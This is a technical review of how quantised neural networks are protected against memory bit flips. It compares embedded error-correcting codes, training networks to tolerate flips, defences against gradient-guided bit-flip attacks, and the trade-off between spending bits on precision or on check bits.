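*ESupNNet* (2026), which proposes a supervising network that detects weight errors, objects to embedded codes on the grounds that the designer could have removed the spare bits beforehand and saved the hardware. The NeurIPS reviewer made much the same objection to the in-place code. By that standard, SANAI's check bits count as overhead. They take up 13 per cent of the model's bits for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, about as much as a SEC-DED code adds for the whole model, and 34 to 38 per cent for four of the ImageNet networks. SANAI's code corrects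 many more flips per codeword, but only in the high-order bits of selected layers. As with the in-place code, the objection is weaker where every weight occupies a whole byte anyway.

### Six-bit and four-bit weights

An INT6 carrier that keeps three bits for its own value can hold three check bits, so if four bits of each protected weight are covered, at most 29 per cent of the weights can be protected. Rahaman and colleagues protected 35 per cent of a six-bit ResNet-18 and reached about 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an error rate of 12 per cent. Protecting that many weights is only just possible, and only if check bits also replace nearly 90 per cent of the unprotected low-order bits in the protected layers. With a smaller protected share, accuracy fell to about 15 per cent. On ImageNet, INT6 needed more check bits than the carriers could hold.

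They also report 93.6 per cent for INT6 with a coverage of 52.8 per cent, but the check bits this needs cannot fit in six bits per weight. Averaged over the model, they would take 3.87 bits per weight, and the protected top bits take another 2.11. That would leave 0.02 bits per weight for everything else, including the values of nearly half the weights. The result requires additional storage, such as the two unused bits in each byte if every six-bit weight is stored in its own byte.

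In INT4, a carrier that keeps three of its four bits has one left for a check bit, and coverage can reach at most 15 per cent with three protected bits. ResNet-18 already needed 19 per cent coverage in INT8, and Rahaman and colleagues expect more layers to become sensitive as precision falls. They estimate that INT4 would need check bits equal to about 70 per cent of the model's bits, while the carriers could spare only 18 per cent.

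This conclusion depends on the strength of the code. SANAI's weaker BCH code corrects 4 flips and stores 32 check bits for every 96 data bits. With one spare bit per carrier and three protected bits, it raises the limit to 50 per cent, so it would fit into INT4. It would suit error rates well below 1 per cent. But every carrier in use would lose half its levels, and far fewer check bits degraded the INT4 language models that Qi and colleagues tested.

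### Does SANAI survive a 12 per cent error rate?

Rahaman and colleagues claim that accuracy stays within about one percentage point of the clean value at bit error rates up to 12 per cent. Eight of the thirteen image classifiers in their main table lost less than 1.5 points at that rate, but four lost between 2 and 8 points, and EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, lost 9.6. A ResNet-18 trained with learned scale factors fell to 27.4 per cent accuracy, and recovered to 85.8 per cent when the coverage was about doubled.

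These tests assume that errors occur only in the protected layers, and not in the layers that hold the check bits. With 19.3 per cent coverage, an error rate of 12 per cent in the protected layers flips only 2.3 per cent of all stored bits. Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for low-voltage memory and Rowhammer. But an engineer who can keep the layers holding the check bits free of errors could store the sensitive layers in that part of the memory instead, and would not need the code.

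The description also fits poorly with some of the results. Raising the coverage of ResNet-18 from 19.3 to 52.8 per cent increased its accuracy at the 12 per cent rate from 93.1 to 95.0 per cent. Protecting more layers could not have helped if errors fell only on protected layers.

Clean carriers make the code much stronger. Flips can then reach only the 48 data bits of a codeword, which receive 5.8 flips on average at a rate of 12 per cent. The code can correct up to 12 flips, and about one codeword in 290 has more. If the 77 check bits can flip as well, the average rises to 15, and about three quarters of the codewords have more flips than the code can correct. This agrees with the rule that a code is reliable only while the error rate stays below $t/n$, here 12/127 or 9.4 per cent.

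Rahaman and colleagues tested one network with errors in the carriers as well. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 93.9 per cent accuracy at an error rate of 6 per cent and 89.3 per cent at 12 per cent, compared with 10.8 per cent without protection. The first result is plausible, since only about 4 per cent of codewords should fail. At the higher rate three quarters should fail, which is difficult to reconcile with the second result. Rahaman and colleagues attribute it to the key, which scatters the check bits, and storing them in sequence did lower accuracy to 78.8 per cent. Scattering helps when errors come in clusters, but it does not change how many independent flips a codeword receives.

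Another pair of results conflicts more directly. With a code that corrects 4 flips and an error rate of 6 per cent, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 2.6 per cent in one test and was 79.9 per cent in another. The tests differed in coverage, in the number of protected bits and probably in how they grouped the weights. By the group's own formula, about 70 per cent of codewords with 96 data bits should fail at that rate even if no check bits flip, so the fall to 2.6 per cent is the expected result. The evidence for 12 per cent is weak until another group repeats the tests with flips in every part of the stored model.

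### Burst errors and the earlier schemes

To compare SANAI with the other schemes, Rahaman and colleagues repeated the burst-error test from the E3-CODE paper, in which errors come in clusters. They took the results of the older schemes from that paper. The table gives the share of its own clean accuracy that each scheme kept, averaged over four classifiers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

| Scheme | Error rate 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
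|---|---|---|---|
| Weight nulling | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| Opportunistic parity | 97% | 88% | 6% |
| Value-aware parity | 98% | 94% | 58% |
| E3-CODE | 99% | 97% | 72% |
| E3-CODE-H | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| SANAI | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Normalising is necessary because most of the older results come from weaker reference models. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ResNet-18 in the older results has a clean accuracy of 82.0 per cent, while SANAI's has 95.1. Dividing by clean accuracy adjusts for this difference, but the two networks may still differ in how well they tolerate errors.

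SANAI's lead over E3-CODE-H comes mainly from compact networks. On ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 kept 99 per cent of its accuracy with SANAI and 92 per cent with E3-CODE-H, while EfficientNet-B0 kept 91 and 83 per cent. E3-CODE-H did slightly better on the two larger ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 kept 98 per cent, compared with 97 for SANAI. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that SANAI quadruples the error rate ResNet-50 can tolerate. Rahaman and Bhunia helped develop both schemes, so the comparison is not an independent test of either.

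The error rates in this table also cannot be compared with those for independent flips. With weight nulling, ResNet-18 lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet at a burst rate of 1.5 per cent. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the same kind of network lost 4.35 points using parity with zeroing when independent flips occurred at a rate of 0.1 per cent. One likely reason is that clustered flips damage fewer weights than the same number of scattered ones.

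SANAI also has limits at higher burst rates. When the rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.5 to 62.6 per cent, although both ResNets on CIFAR-10 stayed above 93 per cent.

### Language models

Rahaman and colleagues also injected random flips into INT8 language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters, leaving out the matrices that turn words into numbers and the output back into words. Without protection, an error rate of 1 per cent raised perplexity to at least several hundred in every model they measured.

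With SANAI and 40 per cent coverage, perplexity barely changed at 6 per cent for the three largest models tested, and Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 7.72. The two smallest models were less robust: GPT-2 rose from 42.9 to 61.1 at 6 per cent and about 1,900 at 8 per cent, and DistilGPT-2 rose from 67.9 to 84.0 and then about 1,700. These tests stop at 8 per cent, so no language-model result supports the headline figure of 12 per cent.

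Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which guessing scores 25 per cent, fell much more than perplexity suggests:

| Model | No flips | 3% | 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 58.5% | 56.5% | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.4% | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.5% | 64.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9% | 70.1% | 51.9% |

Rahaman and colleagues attribute the drop in the two larger models to the location of the check bits. In the MMLU accuracy tests, some check bits had to be stored in the protected layers, where flips could reach them, while in the perplexity tests all of them were stored in carriers without flips. If that is the reason, the MMLU results are more realistic, because bit flips in real memory would rarely leave the check bits untouched.

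### Deliberate attacks

Putting neighbouring weights in different codewords helps more against an attacker than against random flips. Progressive bit search, an attack that uses gradients to find the most damaging flips one after another, tends to pick neighbouring weights in a few early layers. Many of its flips therefore land in the same codewords if neighbours are grouped together.

On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, 500 such flips reduced accuracy to 10.1 per cent. SANAI's weaker code did not help when neighbours shared a codeword. It can correct up to 4 flips per codeword, but 22 codewords had more than 4, and one had 14. When the key scattered the same flips across codewords, none had more than 3, and accuracy returned to 94.9 per cent.

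Compact networks recovered less well. Even with the stronger code, MobileNet-V2 reached only 64.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and EfficientNet-B0 stayed at 10.3 per cent. On ImageNet, the decoder corrected every protected codeword in ResNet-18, but accuracy remained at 1.5 per cent because of flips in the unprotected 90 per cent of the model.

Attacks on language models often flip only sign bits. With $K=4$, each SANAI codeword covers 12 weights, and therefore 12 sign bits, and the code can correct 12 flips per codeword. It is therefore guaranteed to correct any number of sign flips if no other bits, including the check bits, are flipped. In one test, an attack flipped 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the decoder restored the original weights exactly.

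The guarantee covers only protected layers, so the ranking in step 1 is critical. Ten sign flips in one layer of the same model lowered its MMLU score from 71 to 27 per cent. SANAI repaired nothing at 10 or 20 per cent coverage, which left that layer unprotected, but repaired the damage completely at 30 per cent, which included it. For Qwen2-0.5B, ranking layers by the size of their weights missed the attacked layer, while a ranking that also used gradients found it.

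An attacker who knows the layout can overload a codeword by flipping a second bit in some of its weights. On Qwen2-0.5B, this attack needed about 600 flips to do the damage that 26 could do without protection. If the attacker did not know the key, even 1,300 flips had no effect.

Rahaman and colleagues also present the key as a defence against copying, since a thief cannot repair a damaged model without it. But an undamaged copy works without the key, because the code leaves the weights readable. The check bits survived ten rounds of further training at ordinary learning rates, though on the same CIFAR-10 task, which means that the low-order bits of the carriers did not change. An update that alters the carriers would require a new encoding.

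The chip circuit designed to accompany SANAI uses a simpler code, with 14 check bits stored in the lowest bits of every 16 consecutive INT8 weights. The circuit detects any single flip and adds 0.41 per cent to the area of a small accelerator. A version that also corrected flips would need a buffer as large as the weight file and would write wrong weights in about 47 per cent of the blocks with three flips. The circuit therefore only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software, which must read the check bits from the carriers before correcting the layers they protect.

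## Can a network be trained to tolerate flips that are never corrected?

Training for tolerance makes the network's answers depend less on any single weight and leaves wrong weights in place, whereas embedded codes repair or discard them before the network uses them. This training needs no check bits or decoder, and the protection it gives does not fail beyond a fixed number of flips per codeword.

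Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, sought an alternative to error-correcting codes because low-voltage memory often has more flips in a codeword than a SEC-DED code can correct. They combined a carefully chosen quantiser, a limit on the size of the weights, and random bit flips during training. The group extended the method to deliberate attacks in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). Their main test network has 5.5 million weights and classifies CIFAR-10 images. With the weights stored in INT8, a bit error rate of 1 per cent flips about 440,000 bits. The accuracies below are averages over 50 random patterns of flips.

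### Small changes to the quantiser

Stutz and colleagues changed the quantiser one step at a time and trained a network with each version. Each row of the table after the second keeps the changes above it:

| INT8 quantiser | No flips | Bit error rate 0.05% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale factor for the whole network | 95.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| One scale factor per layer | 95.6% | 94.5% | 75.2% |
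| Range from the smallest to the largest weight | 95.6% | 93.5% | 59.2% |
| Unsigned integers | 95.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer instead of truncating | 95.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, so comparing quantisers by clean accuracy alone would miss how much they differ in resistance to bit flips. The largest gain comes from fitting the range to each layer, which fits the earlier finding that the range matters more than the number of bits. Rounding matters most in INT4. An INT4 network with truncation had a clean accuracy of 94.2 per cent, but this fell to 9.6 per cent at a bit error rate of 0.05 per cent. The same design with rounding kept an accuracy of 94.3 per cent at that error rate. Stutz and colleagues explain that a network can learn to compensate for truncation during training, but flips magnify the remaining errors.

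The gain from unsigned integers is harder to explain. The reason given is that a sign bit makes little sense when the range is not centred on zero. But a flip in bit $j$ changes the integer by $2^j$ steps in either format, so the errors are equally large. The gain may come from truncation, which works differently once all the numbers are positive, or from chance differences between training runs.

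### Why a limit on the weights helps

During training, Stutz and colleagues clip every weight to a range from $-w_{\max}$ to $w_{\max}$. Making the weights smaller would not by itself make the network more resistant to bit flips. Halving every weight in a layer also halves the scale factor and leaves the stored integers unchanged. The error from a flip then halves along with the weights, so its relative size stays the same, and the network usually gives the same answers as it did before the halving.

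Clipping works because it limits the size of the weights while the training loss favours large gaps between scores. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is low only when the network assigns a high probability to the correct label, which requires that label's score to be far above the others. A network with a few very large weights can produce such a gap easily, but a clipped network has to add up many moderate contributions.

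Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and must output 1. It could use one weight of 1 and nine of 0, or ten weights of 0.1. With one weight of 1, the quantisation range has to reach 1, so a flip in the top bit of any of the ten weights, including the zeros, changes the output by about 1. With ten weights of 0.1, the range ends at 0.1, so the same flip changes the output by about 0.1.

The error formula for integer weights leads to the same conclusion. If $M$ is the largest weight and $\sigma$ the typical weight (the root mean square), flips at a rate $p$ add errors to INT8 weights with a relative power of

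$$1.35\,p\left(\frac{M}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Rescaling changes $M$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor and so leaves their ratio unchanged, whereas clipping reduces it. Before clipping, Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of −0.65 decibels at a bit error rate of 1 per cent, which means that the errors had slightly more power than the weights. By the formula, the largest weight was therefore about nine times the typical one. If the weights filled the range evenly, the largest would be only 1.7 times the typical one, and the errors would have 4 per cent of the weights' power.

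A further experiment supports this explanation. With $w_{\max}=0.15$, the network kept 86.9 per cent accuracy at a bit error rate of 1 per cent. When Stutz and colleagues used the same clipping but trained the network towards 90 per cent confidence instead of 100, accuracy at that error rate fell to 70.6 per cent. The lower target required smaller scores, so training put less pressure on the network to spread its computation over many weights.

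The weight limit $w_{\max}$ must not be too tight. Lowering it to 0.05 raised accuracy at a flip rate of 1 per cent to 92.8 per cent, but reduced clean accuracy by about one point. At 0.025, the network could no longer produce confident answers, and clean accuracy fell to 92.9 per cent. Setting a separate limit for each layer gave better results, because the first and last layers normally have much larger weights than the rest.

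### Flipping bits during training

The third measure exposes the network to flips while it learns. For each batch of images, the training program clips and quantises the weights and computes the loss. It then flips each stored bit with probability $p$ and computes the loss again with the damaged weights. The two losses together determine how to change the undamaged, full-precision copy:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\tilde w),y)+\mathcal{L}(f(x;w),y)\big],\qquad \tilde w=Q^{-1}\big(\mathrm{BErr}_p(Q(w))\big)$$

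Here $f(x;w)$ is the network's output for image $x$, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. $Q$ quantises the weights, $\mathrm{BErr}_p$ flips the bits, and $Q^{-1}$ turns the integers back into weights. The second term preserves clean accuracy. Flips from the start can prevent the network from learning anything, so the program adds them only once the clean loss falls below a set value.

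| Format and method | No flips | Bit error rate 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8, improved quantiser only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| INT8, with clipping per layer | 95.0% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| INT8, with clipping and random flips | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| INT4, with clipping per layer | 95.4% | 93.9% | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| INT4, with clipping and random flips | 95.2% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% |

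Clipping provides most of the benefit. Training with random flips adds between 0.2 and 1.2 points, and the gain grows with the error rate. At the same bit error rate, INT4 has half as many flips as INT8 and does nearly as well.

The aim was to save energy. In measurements on 32 SRAM arrays, lowering the voltage until 1 per cent of bits failed cut the energy per memory access by about 30 per cent, compared with the lowest error-free voltage. In the longer paper, the saving was about 20 per cent in INT8, with accuracy falling by less than 0.8 percentage points, and about 30 per cent in INT4, with accuracy falling by less than 2 points. These savings are for memory access only, so the percentage saved across a whole chip would be smaller.

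The flips used in training must also be random. Earlier methods trained a network on the faulty cells of one chip. Stutz and colleagues imitated this with a fixed pattern covering 2.5 per cent of the bits, and the network reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on that pattern. Its accuracy fell to 85.9 per cent at a higher voltage, where only some of the same cells failed, so it had come to rely on the faults. A version with clipped weights reached only 38.4 per cent on new random patterns at the same 2.5 per cent error rate.

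Networks trained on random flips adapted better to real chips. On a chip whose errors looked random, accuracy was 92.4 per cent with 2.75 per cent of bits failing. On another, where the errors ran along columns and mostly turned 0s into 1s, accuracy was 92.7 per cent, but with only 1.08 per cent of bits failing, so the pattern of errors still makes some difference.

### Learning the range

Finding a good $w_{\max}$ takes repeated training runs. Chitsaz Zade Allaf (2023), in *Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs*, lets each layer learn its own limit $\alpha$ instead. Weights outside the range push $\alpha$ up or down through the training loss, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\alpha^2$ pulls it towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a narrower range and more tolerance. The trade-off is clear in an INT4 ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

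| $\lambda$ | No flips | Bit error rate 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 69.3% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 65.1% | 47.3% |

At a bit error rate of 0.2 per cent, the learned ranges kept accuracy above 65 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the per-layer clipping of Stutz and colleagues. No setting kept the loss of accuracy on ImageNet tolerable at a bit error rate of 1 per cent, although networks for CIFAR-10 lose little accuracy at that rate. The INT8 version lost even more accuracy at the same bit error rates.

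The thesis also estimates energy for a whole accelerator, with only the weights in unreliable memory. For 93 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the learned ranges needed about 140 microjoules per image, compared with 203 for the nearest competitor. The figures come from a simulation, and each method could use whichever ResNet size and voltage suited it best.

### Wider margins instead of flips

Training with random flips is slower, since the program has to decide for every bit whether to flip it and, in the method of Stutz and colleagues, compute the loss a second time. Yayla and Kumar (2026) avoid this in *MCEL* by changing only the loss. They start from the margin, the difference between the highest and second-highest output scores. Flipped weights shift the scores, but the answer stays the same as long as the same label has the highest score. If the correct label leads by 10 points, flips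 that lower its score by 4 and raise the runner-up's by 3 leave it 3 points ahead, but the same flips would change the answer if it led by only 5.

Ordinary cross-entropy stops widening the margin early. With a lead of 10, the loss is only about 0.00005, so the example hardly affects training any more. MCEL subtracts a fixed amount $m$ from the correct label's score before computing the loss:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\tilde y_i-m}}{e^{\tilde y_i-m}+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{\tilde y_j}},\qquad \tilde y_k=L\tanh\!\left(\frac{\hat y_k}{L}\right)$$

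The raw score for label $k$ is $\hat y_k$, and $i$ is the correct label. With $m=32$, a lead of 10 now gives a loss of about 22, so training keeps widening the margin. The hyperbolic tangent leaves small scores almost unchanged and keeps all scores between $-L$ and $L$, with $L=100$ in the experiments. The subtraction applies only during training.

The bound stops the network from multiplying all its scores by a large number, which would increase the margin and the disturbance from flips by the same factor. Clipping works for the same reason. Yayla and Kumar say the bound is needed because the network could otherwise lower all its scores together, but a common shift doesn't change this loss.

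The tests of MCEL covered four image classifiers with weights of one, two, four and eight bits. At a bit error rate of 1 per cent, a 4-bit network for classifying clothing images was 15.3 percentage points more accurate when trained with MCEL than with ordinary cross-entropy. The gains were substantial at two and four bits but smaller at eight, where a ResNet-18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet remained sensitive to bit flips. With 2-bit weights, the ResNet-18 trained poorly even with ordinary cross-entropy, reaching only about 60 per cent accuracy.

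Yayla and Kumar present MCEL as the first method that makes multi-bit quantised networks tolerant without injecting flips. Clipping had already done this in 2020, and in the longer paper clipping alone raised INT8 accuracy at a 1 per cent error rate from 68.0 to 93.0 per cent. For multi-bit networks, Yayla and Kumar compare MCEL only with ordinary cross-entropy, so it is unclear whether MCEL improves on clipping or would add anything to it. The two may well work together, since clipping depends on the requirement for large score differences, which MCEL strengthens.

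### Flips chosen by an attacker

Tolerance of random flips goes only so far against an attacker, who can look for the few bits that matter most. Stutz and colleagues built an attack that follows the gradient of the loss to find the most harmful changes to the weights. It keeps the largest changes, up to a fixed number, and flips one bit in each of those weights. They then used the attack in training. Adversarial bit-error training minimises the loss under the worst flips the attack can find:

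$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde v}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;Q^{-1}(\tilde v)),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde v$ is any set of stored integers that differs from $Q(w)$ in at most $\epsilon$ bits, with no more than one in each weight. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy over 80 attempts with different settings and starting points:

| INT8 network | 160 chosen flips | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
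| Improved quantiser only | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| With clipping | 79.5% | 39.2% | 16.1% |
| With clipping and random flips | 85.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% |
| With clipping and adversarial flips | 84.8% | 73.8% | 22.6% |

The same type of network that tolerates 440,000 random flips fails after 640 chosen ones. Adversarial training clearly helps at 320 flips, but training with many more than 160 flips became too difficult to improve the results. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more categories, accuracy under 160 flips was 39 per cent with adversarial training and 23 per cent with training on random flips. At 240 flips, the accuracy of every version was close to chance.

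The number of flips a network can tolerate depends as much on the attack as on the defence. Progressive bit search, the older attack, needed 2,253 flips on average to bring a network trained on random flips below 10 per cent accuracy. The newer attack brought accuracy almost that low with 640.

Binary weights also withstood an early attack better than a later one. They have no high-order bits for an attacker to target. *Understanding and Taming Deterministic Model Bit Flip Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* reports that progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to defeat a binarised ResNet-20 as an undefended one, and 480 times as many for VGG-11. According to Stutz and colleagues, breaking the binarised ResNet-20 took 541 flips. A later attack, which pushes the network towards one chosen label, broke it with 35.

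A later defence, RA-BNN, adds neurons to a binary network during training to recover lost accuracy. According to Chitsaz Zade Allaf's survey of defences, it withstands 125 times as many flips as its baseline, but the model is larger. Binarisation therefore forces an attacker to flip more bits, though how many more depends heavily on the attack. MCEL also helped binary networks tolerate random flips. It did better than an earlier margin-based loss on photographs of house numbers and slightly worse on images of clothing.

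Learned ranges also force an attacker to flip more bits. Progressive bit search needed 10.6 times as many flips against an INT4 ResNet-18 with learned ranges on ImageNet as against an ordinary one. For an INT8 network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the factor was only 2.4, compared with 7.2 for per-layer clipping.

### Tolerance of altered images is a different property

Attackers can also alter the input instead of the weights, for example by changing pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Soltan Mohammadi, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *RESQ*, train networks against both altered images and random bit flips. Their method has three stages after ordinary training:

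1. They train the network to give similar scores for an image and for a copy without its lowest bits, so that tiny changes to pixels matter less.
2. They freeze the layers that seem most important for this, then inject random flips into the others. The loss penalises any difference between the outputs with intact and damaged weights.
3. They search for a suitable number of bits per weight, quantise the network and store the top bits of each weight three times, with a majority vote when the network reads them.

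The first stage made ResNet-18 less tolerant of bit flips. *Mind the Scaling Factors* likewise found that networks trained against altered images fail more easily under hardware errors. The second stage improved tolerance of both bit flips and altered images, though ResNet-18 remained less tolerant of flips than it was originally.

After the third stage, ResNet-18 kept 74.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bit error rate of 1 per cent, compared with 10.0 per cent for an ordinary quantised network. Fault training had not restored the original tolerance, so much of this gain probably comes from the tripled bits. Tripling one bit of an INT8 weight adds 25 per cent to its memory. RESQ combines training with redundancy, so its final results do not show what training achieves alone.

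The effect on clean accuracy is also unclear. Soltan Mohammadi and colleagues say that their method does not sacrifice it, yet in one of their tables the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100 falls from 85.3 to 73.1 per cent. In the same table ResNet-18 drops from 92.8 to 91.7 per cent, but another table swaps these figures, listing 92.8 per cent for the protected network and 91.7 per cent for the unprotected one.

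### What training cannot promise

Unlike a SEC-DED code, a tolerant network offers no guarantee for a single flip. Its accuracy is an average over many patterns of flips, and one flip may still change the answer for a particular image. Stutz and colleagues provide a statistical bound on the average error under random flips, but a guarantee for individual flips would require a proof about the finished network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) takes this approach.

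Training a network to tolerate flips in its weights also does little to protect its other data. In the INT8 network trained on random flips in its weights, a bit error rate of 0.5 per cent in the intermediate results reduced accuracy to 80.2 per cent. Training against flips in weights, inputs and intermediate results together made the network more robust but lowered its accuracy without flips from 95.4 to 90.8 per cent.

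Training with random flips is harder on larger tasks. It improved on clipping alone by less on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Chitsaz Zade Allaf found that ImageNet networks had difficulty learning with even a few injected flips. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary INT4 ResNet-20 learned with 0.5 per cent of its bits flipped but not with 1 per cent. Stutz and colleagues used clipping to train INT4 networks at 1 per cent.

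All the networks in these experiments are image classifiers far smaller than a large language model. The random-flip training of Stutz and colleagues computes the loss twice per batch, which would roughly double the computation in a training run. Chitsaz Zade Allaf computes it only once, with the damaged weights, so the extra computation is mainly in choosing the flips. Clipping and MCEL add almost no computation to each step but still require training. Stutz and colleagues say that clipping and a variant of random-flip training can also prepare a network for post-training quantisation, though the network must still be trained first.

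Yayla and Kumar add that MCEL does not carry over directly to models that generate text or other structured outputs. A language model scores every possible next word, so it has a margin. But several words are often equally good, and training the model to score one far above the others would make it worse at its task.

### Clipping and embedded check bits compete for the same bits

Embedded codes such as the one by Guan and colleagues rely on weights whose high-order bits are unused. Clipping weights to make a network tolerate flips leaves fewer of those bits unused, because the scale factor shrinks with the range and the weights spread out to fill it. If INT8 weights filled their range evenly, half of them would need bit 6. Only one block in 128 would then have seven small weights in the required positions, and retraining to make room for the code would have to undo much of the effect of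 clipping.

The bell-curve estimate of redundancy is less extreme. When the largest weight is nine times the typical one, as in the unclipped network of Stutz and colleagues, a block of eight INT8 weights has about 17 redundant bits. If clipping reduced that ratio to three, about 4 would remain, fewer than the seven a SEC-DED code needs. Guan and colleagues also clip weights, but they keep the scale factor large so that the top bit stays unused. Clipping can therefore make room for a code if the scale factor stays large, or make the network more tolerant if the scale factor shrinks with the weights.

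Replacing low-order bits with check bits may do less harm in a network trained to tolerate flips. Overwriting the lowest bit in seven of every eight INT8 weights causes an average squared error about 500 times smaller than a bit error rate of 1 per cent does. In INT4, storing seven check bits in the lowest bits of sixteen weights causes about as much squared error as a bit error rate of 0.26 per cent. The INT4 network trained on random flips lost 1.1 points of accuracy at a bit error rate of 0.5 per cent, so the check bits would probably reduce its accuracy by less than that. This estimate assumes that many small errors do as much harm as a few large ones with the same total squared error.

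For random flips, the code would bring only a modest gain in return. At a bit error rate of 0.1 per cent, the tolerant INT8 network loses 0.4 points, so correction could recover at most that much. At 1 per cent, nearly half of all flips share a 64-bit codeword with another flip, so the code would only roughly halve the error rate, a gain of about 0.8 points by the figures above. The stronger reason to add a code is that it guarantees correction of any single flip in a codeword, so an attacker must place at least two flips in the same codeword.

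Neither Stutz and colleagues nor Chitsaz Zade Allaf tested check bits inside their clipped weights, so these estimates still need to be tested by experiment. In a related case, a ResNet-18 with learned scale factors needed extra coverage from SANAI, although it was not trained to tolerate flips. This suggests that a code tuned for ordinary quantised networks may not suit a network with a tighter range.

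## Is a bit of memory better spent on precision or on protection?

When total memory is fixed, each bit can either make the rounding finer or help repair bit flips. Engineers choose how many bits each weight gets when they choose a quantiser, so they can round a little more coarsely and use the freed memory for check bits, which then don't have to fit inside the weights.

### Compress first, then add redundancy

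Information theory's general answer is source-channel separation, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. A system can first compress its data until no redundancy is left, without considering errors. It can then add check bits suited to the memory's error rate, whatever the data mean. If the blocks are long enough, no combined design does better. By this reasoning, idle high-order bits in INT8 weights are a waste, because they correct no errors until they are used as check bits.

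The theory also gives the lowest possible price of protection. If bits flip independently at a rate $p$, each stored bit can carry at most $1-h(p)$ bits of data, where

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An ideal code would need only 1.2 per cent extra memory at a bit error rate of 0.001, and 8.8 per cent at 0.01. A SEC-DED code for 64 data bits takes 12.5 per cent, and at a rate of 0.001 it still leaves about 7 per cent of the flips unrepaired.

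The gap arises because the blocks are short. In a block of a million bits, the share of flipped bits hardly varies, so a code can carry just enough check bits to correct that share. A 72-bit codeword usually has no flips at all and occasionally has two or three, so it needs check bits that mostly go unused. Longer blocks would narrow the gap, but the decoder would have to read a whole block to fetch one weight.

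Short codes also let some errors through, so it matters which bits those errors hit. A perfect code would repair every bit, so the design would not need to treat the sign bit differently from the lowest bit. And Shannon's result applies to losses that add up over the data, such as the squared error of each weight, but accuracy does not add up this way. Thousands of small errors may leave every answer unchanged, while a single large error in a sensitive layer may change many answers.

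### Two ways to spend 72 bits

Seventy-two bits can hold eight INT8 weights with the eight check bits of a SEC-DED code, or eight 9-bit weights with no code. The ninth bit halves the step size. Rounding causes an average squared error of $s^2/12$ for a step of $s$, so the extra bit saves three quarters of that, or $s^2/16$. If the largest weight is $M$, unrepaired flips add an average squared error of about $\tfrac{4}{3}pM^2$. With $s\approx M/2^{b-1}$, the two amounts are equal at

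$$p^*\approx\tfrac{3}{16}\,4^{-b}$$

Below this bit error rate, weights with $b+1$ bits and no code have a smaller total error than weights with $b$ bits and a code. Above it, the coded weights do better, as long as one bit per weight is enough for a code that corrects nearly all the flips. The threshold does not depend on the largest weight, so narrowing the range of the weights does not change it. Removing one bit from each weight raises the threshold about fourfold.

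The table gives more exact figures, which include the flips that the codes fail to repair:

| Weights with a code | Weights without a code | Total bits | Code is better above a bit error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight INT8, 8 check bits | eight with 9 bits | 72 | 0.000003 |
| sixteen INT4, 8 check bits | eight with 5 bits, eight with 4 | 72 | 0.0004 |
| sixteen with 3 bits, code for two flips | sixteen INT4 | 64 | 0.0045 |

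For ResNet-18, the first threshold is about 300 flips in the whole network. At a rate of 0.0001, the 9-bit weights without a code already have about 22 times the squared error of the INT8 weights with one. The ninth bit would probably not improve accuracy anyway, since eight bits are usually enough to preserve it.

For INT4, the flip rate must be more than a hundred times higher before the code is worthwhile, because INT4's rounding errors are so much larger. At a rate of 0.0001, it is still better to use half a bit per weight for precision. At 0.001, the code is better, leaving about two thirds of the squared error that the extra precision would. Going from INT4 to three bits would free 16 bits in every block, more than enough to correct two flips, but the coarser rounding is worthwhile only at error rates typical of low-voltage memory.

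These thresholds are based only on total squared error, so they don't distinguish a few large errors from many small ones with the same total. Retraining would also change the thresholds, because it can recover accuracy lost to rounding but can't adjust the weights for random flips whose locations aren't known in advance.

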